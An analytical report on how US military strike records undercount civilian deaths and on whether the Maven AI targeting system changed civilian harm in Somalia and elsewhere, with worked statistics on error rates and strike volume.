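Strike reports are especially likely to miss misidentifications. If a drone crew takes a farmer for a fighter and kills him, the report lists one dead fighter, and his death is added to the civilian casualty figures only if someone later finds out who he was. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Lewis and a colleague wrote that the military should expect to undercount such cases when it has few troops on the ground. This may explain part of the gap between Afghanistan, where American troops were often close enough to learn who they had killed, and the air war in Iraq and Syria.

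The military's reviews did little to correct the problem. According to Khan, officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. They regularly dismissed reports because video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too short to tell. In many cases the command that had approved a strike also reviewed it.

Counts of civilian deaths from a single strike can therefore vary widely. In July 2016 American forces bombed what they thought were three Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. A military investigation later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. Khan's team visited the hamlet, found that the targets were houses where villagers had taken shelter, and documented more than 120 civilian deaths. Residents said there was no sign of the Islamic State near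 the houses. By their account the strike was a misidentification, whereas the military's account makes it a successful attack with collateral damage.

Official figures for Somalia have been even less complete. The Intercept (2019) reported that US Africa Command, which runs American operations there, tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in 2018 and judged two credible. A document and a former commander's remarks suggested that the command might be counting every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant. When Airwars began monitoring Somalia, it estimated that US actions had killed 71 to 139 civilians since 2007, while the command admitted to killing two. Airwars' counts can also be too high, since relatives may describe a dead fighter as a civilian and witnesses may blame the US for another country's strike.

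DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in the country by early December 2026, but stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published the first analysis of civilian deaths before and after Maven's arrival in a war. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before December 2017, when Maven reached the Baledogle air base in Somalia, with the two years after. Airwars published its version as *Maven's dawn* (2026). The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and adds deaths per strike.

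| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Alleged US strikes** | 64 | 153 |
| **Civilians killed (minimum)** | 25 | 79 |
| **Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians** | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| **Minimum deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 are therefore due to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike.

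The change per strike is also less certain than the change in the total. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in four or five, even if the underlying risk had not changed. The totals also depend on what Airwars includes. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Common Dreams cites an Airwars minimum of 92 for the whole period since 2007, so the 104 and the 92 are probably based on different standards of evidence.

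The rules for American strikes changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this meant that strikes no longer required near certainty that noncombatants would not be injured or killed. Donald Bolduc, who then headed American special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof for who could be targeted "changed dramatically". The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that forces could now attack anyone they deemed a member of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, even if the person posed no threat to the US. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack. Bot Mutiny also mentions that officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and that the military made more use of private contractors.

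Each of these changes could increase both the number of strikes and the share that harmed civilians, with or without new software. Strikes began to surge in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes several months under the looser rules. The comparison therefore does not cleanly separate the two sets of rules either.

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not. Some of the later strikes probably did not use it, because the operators in Somalia disconnected the software soon after it arrived. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair answer to claims that it did. But the same figures are also consistent with Maven having made matters worse, made no difference, or prevented some deaths in a campaign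 that was becoming more dangerous for other reasons. The analysis calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from the available cases.

### A vehicle that people had missed

One strike is easier to connect to the software. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack.

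Helicopters fired on the vehicle. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

As far as the published account goes, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a true positive in a test of vehicle detection. The mistake was judging the people inside to be a threat, and nothing published suggests that Maven made that judgement. The commander had to make it during a raid, as the vehicle approached his forces, and may have had very little time.

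The detection still mattered, because the commander could hardly have attacked a vehicle that nobody had noticed. Better detection can therefore lead to more wrongful attacks if the judgement that follows does not improve. Suppose 100 civilian vehicles pass near a series of raids, and commanders wrongly attack one in 50 of those that observers notice. If observers notice 50 vehicles, commanders attack one. If software raises the number noticed to 100, commanders attack two, although neither the software nor the commanders have become less accurate.

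### Whether better recognition would have prevented the Kabul strike

Supporters of Maven make the opposite argument about an attack in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed at least 182 people at the city's airport. American forces followed a Toyota Corolla that they believed was part of another plot and fired a missile at it, killing ten civilians. Airwars reports that the forces had wrongly identified the driver, the aid worker Zemari Ahmedi, as an Islamic State militant.

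The strike did not involve Maven. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who blamed resistance at Google for delaying AI on military drone feeds, and wrote that without the delay the ten "would have been alive". That is possible but hard to support from the facts, since the crew had no trouble seeing the car. In an NPR interview carried by Yellowstone Public Radio (2022), Khan described the drone video as showing a civilian driving around Kabul and doing his job. An object detector would have labelled the Corolla a car and its driver a person, which the crew already knew. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes the strike to confirmation bias, saying the operators took ambiguous information as evidence of a legitimate target.

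Lewis and Ilachinski propose a different kind of software, which watches the area around a target and warns the crew when more people appear. They examined the Kabul strike, in which seven of the dead were children, and concluded that several such tools could have addressed its causes and possibly averted the harm. In more than half of the credible cases in Khan's records, one or two civilians entered the target area after forces had fired. A warning at that point helps only if the crew can still divert the weapon, so the software would have to watch a wider area and warn the crew earlier.

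Lewis and Ilachinski also suggest software that would give staff reasons not to attack. It could detect when a drone has lost a suspect's car in traffic and started following another, identify the red cross on a roof, or compare old images of a site with new ones. However, they observe that militaries do not seem to choose new equipment for how well it protects civilians.

### Fewer errors per strike, more errors in total

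Software that lowers the error rate can still lead to more wrongful attacks if it also increases the number of strikes. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes, 10% of them wrongful, then adopts software that halves the error rate and speeds up targeting tenfold. If it then carries out ten times as many strikes, 50 of the 1,000 will be wrongful, compared with 10 before.

| Strikes | Error rate | Wrongful attacks | Correct attacks |
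|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| **100** | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| **1,000** | 5% | 50 | 950 |
| **1,000** | 1% | 10 | 990 |

The software prevents five wrongful attacks if the number of strikes stays the same, but if the number rises to 1,000, there are 40 more wrongful attacks than before. To keep the total from rising, an army that doubles its strikes must halve its error rate, and one that carries out ten times as many must cut the rate to a tenth. In a large war, even a very low error rate can mean many wrongful attacks. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If 1% of those strikes were wrongful, that would be 135 wrongful attacks.

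An army can choose to use greater accuracy to reduce harm or to attack more. Lewis told Khan that the US military had mostly used earlier technology to attack more. He said of precision weapons and similar capabilities that "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians". Such weapons had instead made it possible to attack in city streets where commanders might previously have held back.

The objection is weaker if the army would have carried out the 1,000 strikes anyway. Without the software, 100 of them would have been wrongful, so the software would have prevented 50 wrongful strikes. The extra strikes might also replace artillery fire or shorten the war, reducing deaths that this table does not count. But the last 900 targets may have a higher error rate than the first 100, since staff usually attack the best-supported targets first. If the error rate is 2% among the first 100 and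 5% overall, it is about 5.3% among the rest.

### Records that would allow a fair comparison

Armies have collected better data than this. The international force in Afghanistan started tracking civilian harm in late 2008, and CNA used its data to calculate the share of operations that harmed civilians. Changes based on CNA's analysis reduced civilian harm by 20% within a year. In January 2011 CNA noticed that the rates were rising for several types of operation and warned headquarters. Headquarters changed its procedures, and the rates fell again. The human baseline therefore changes with procedures. If an army introduces better software and stricter rules in the same month, it could credit the software with a fall in civilian harm that came from the rules.

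To separate software errors from human errors, the Pentagon would need a record of every strike, including those that nobody complained about. Each entry would state whether software proposed the target, which version and threshold staff used, what other evidence they had, how long they spent reviewing the target and which rules applied. Investigators from outside the command would then establish who was hit in a random sample of strikes, using witness accounts as well as video. The record would also need to include recommendations that staff rejected, to show how many errors people caught.

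Analysts could then compare strikes that used the software with strikes that did not, in the same region and months and under the same rules. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that the rate of civilian harm also depends on the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation. Analysts would need about 430 strikes in each group to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 5% one with reasonable confidence. The Somalia analysis has half that many in total.

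Such a comparison becomes harder as the software spreads, because if Maven supports nearly every strike, few strikes made without it remain to compare with. The military could still run the software on archived video of strikes in which investigators have identified the victims, mixed with recordings of strikes that hit the right target. This would show what the software would have flagged, but not how a commander would have responded.
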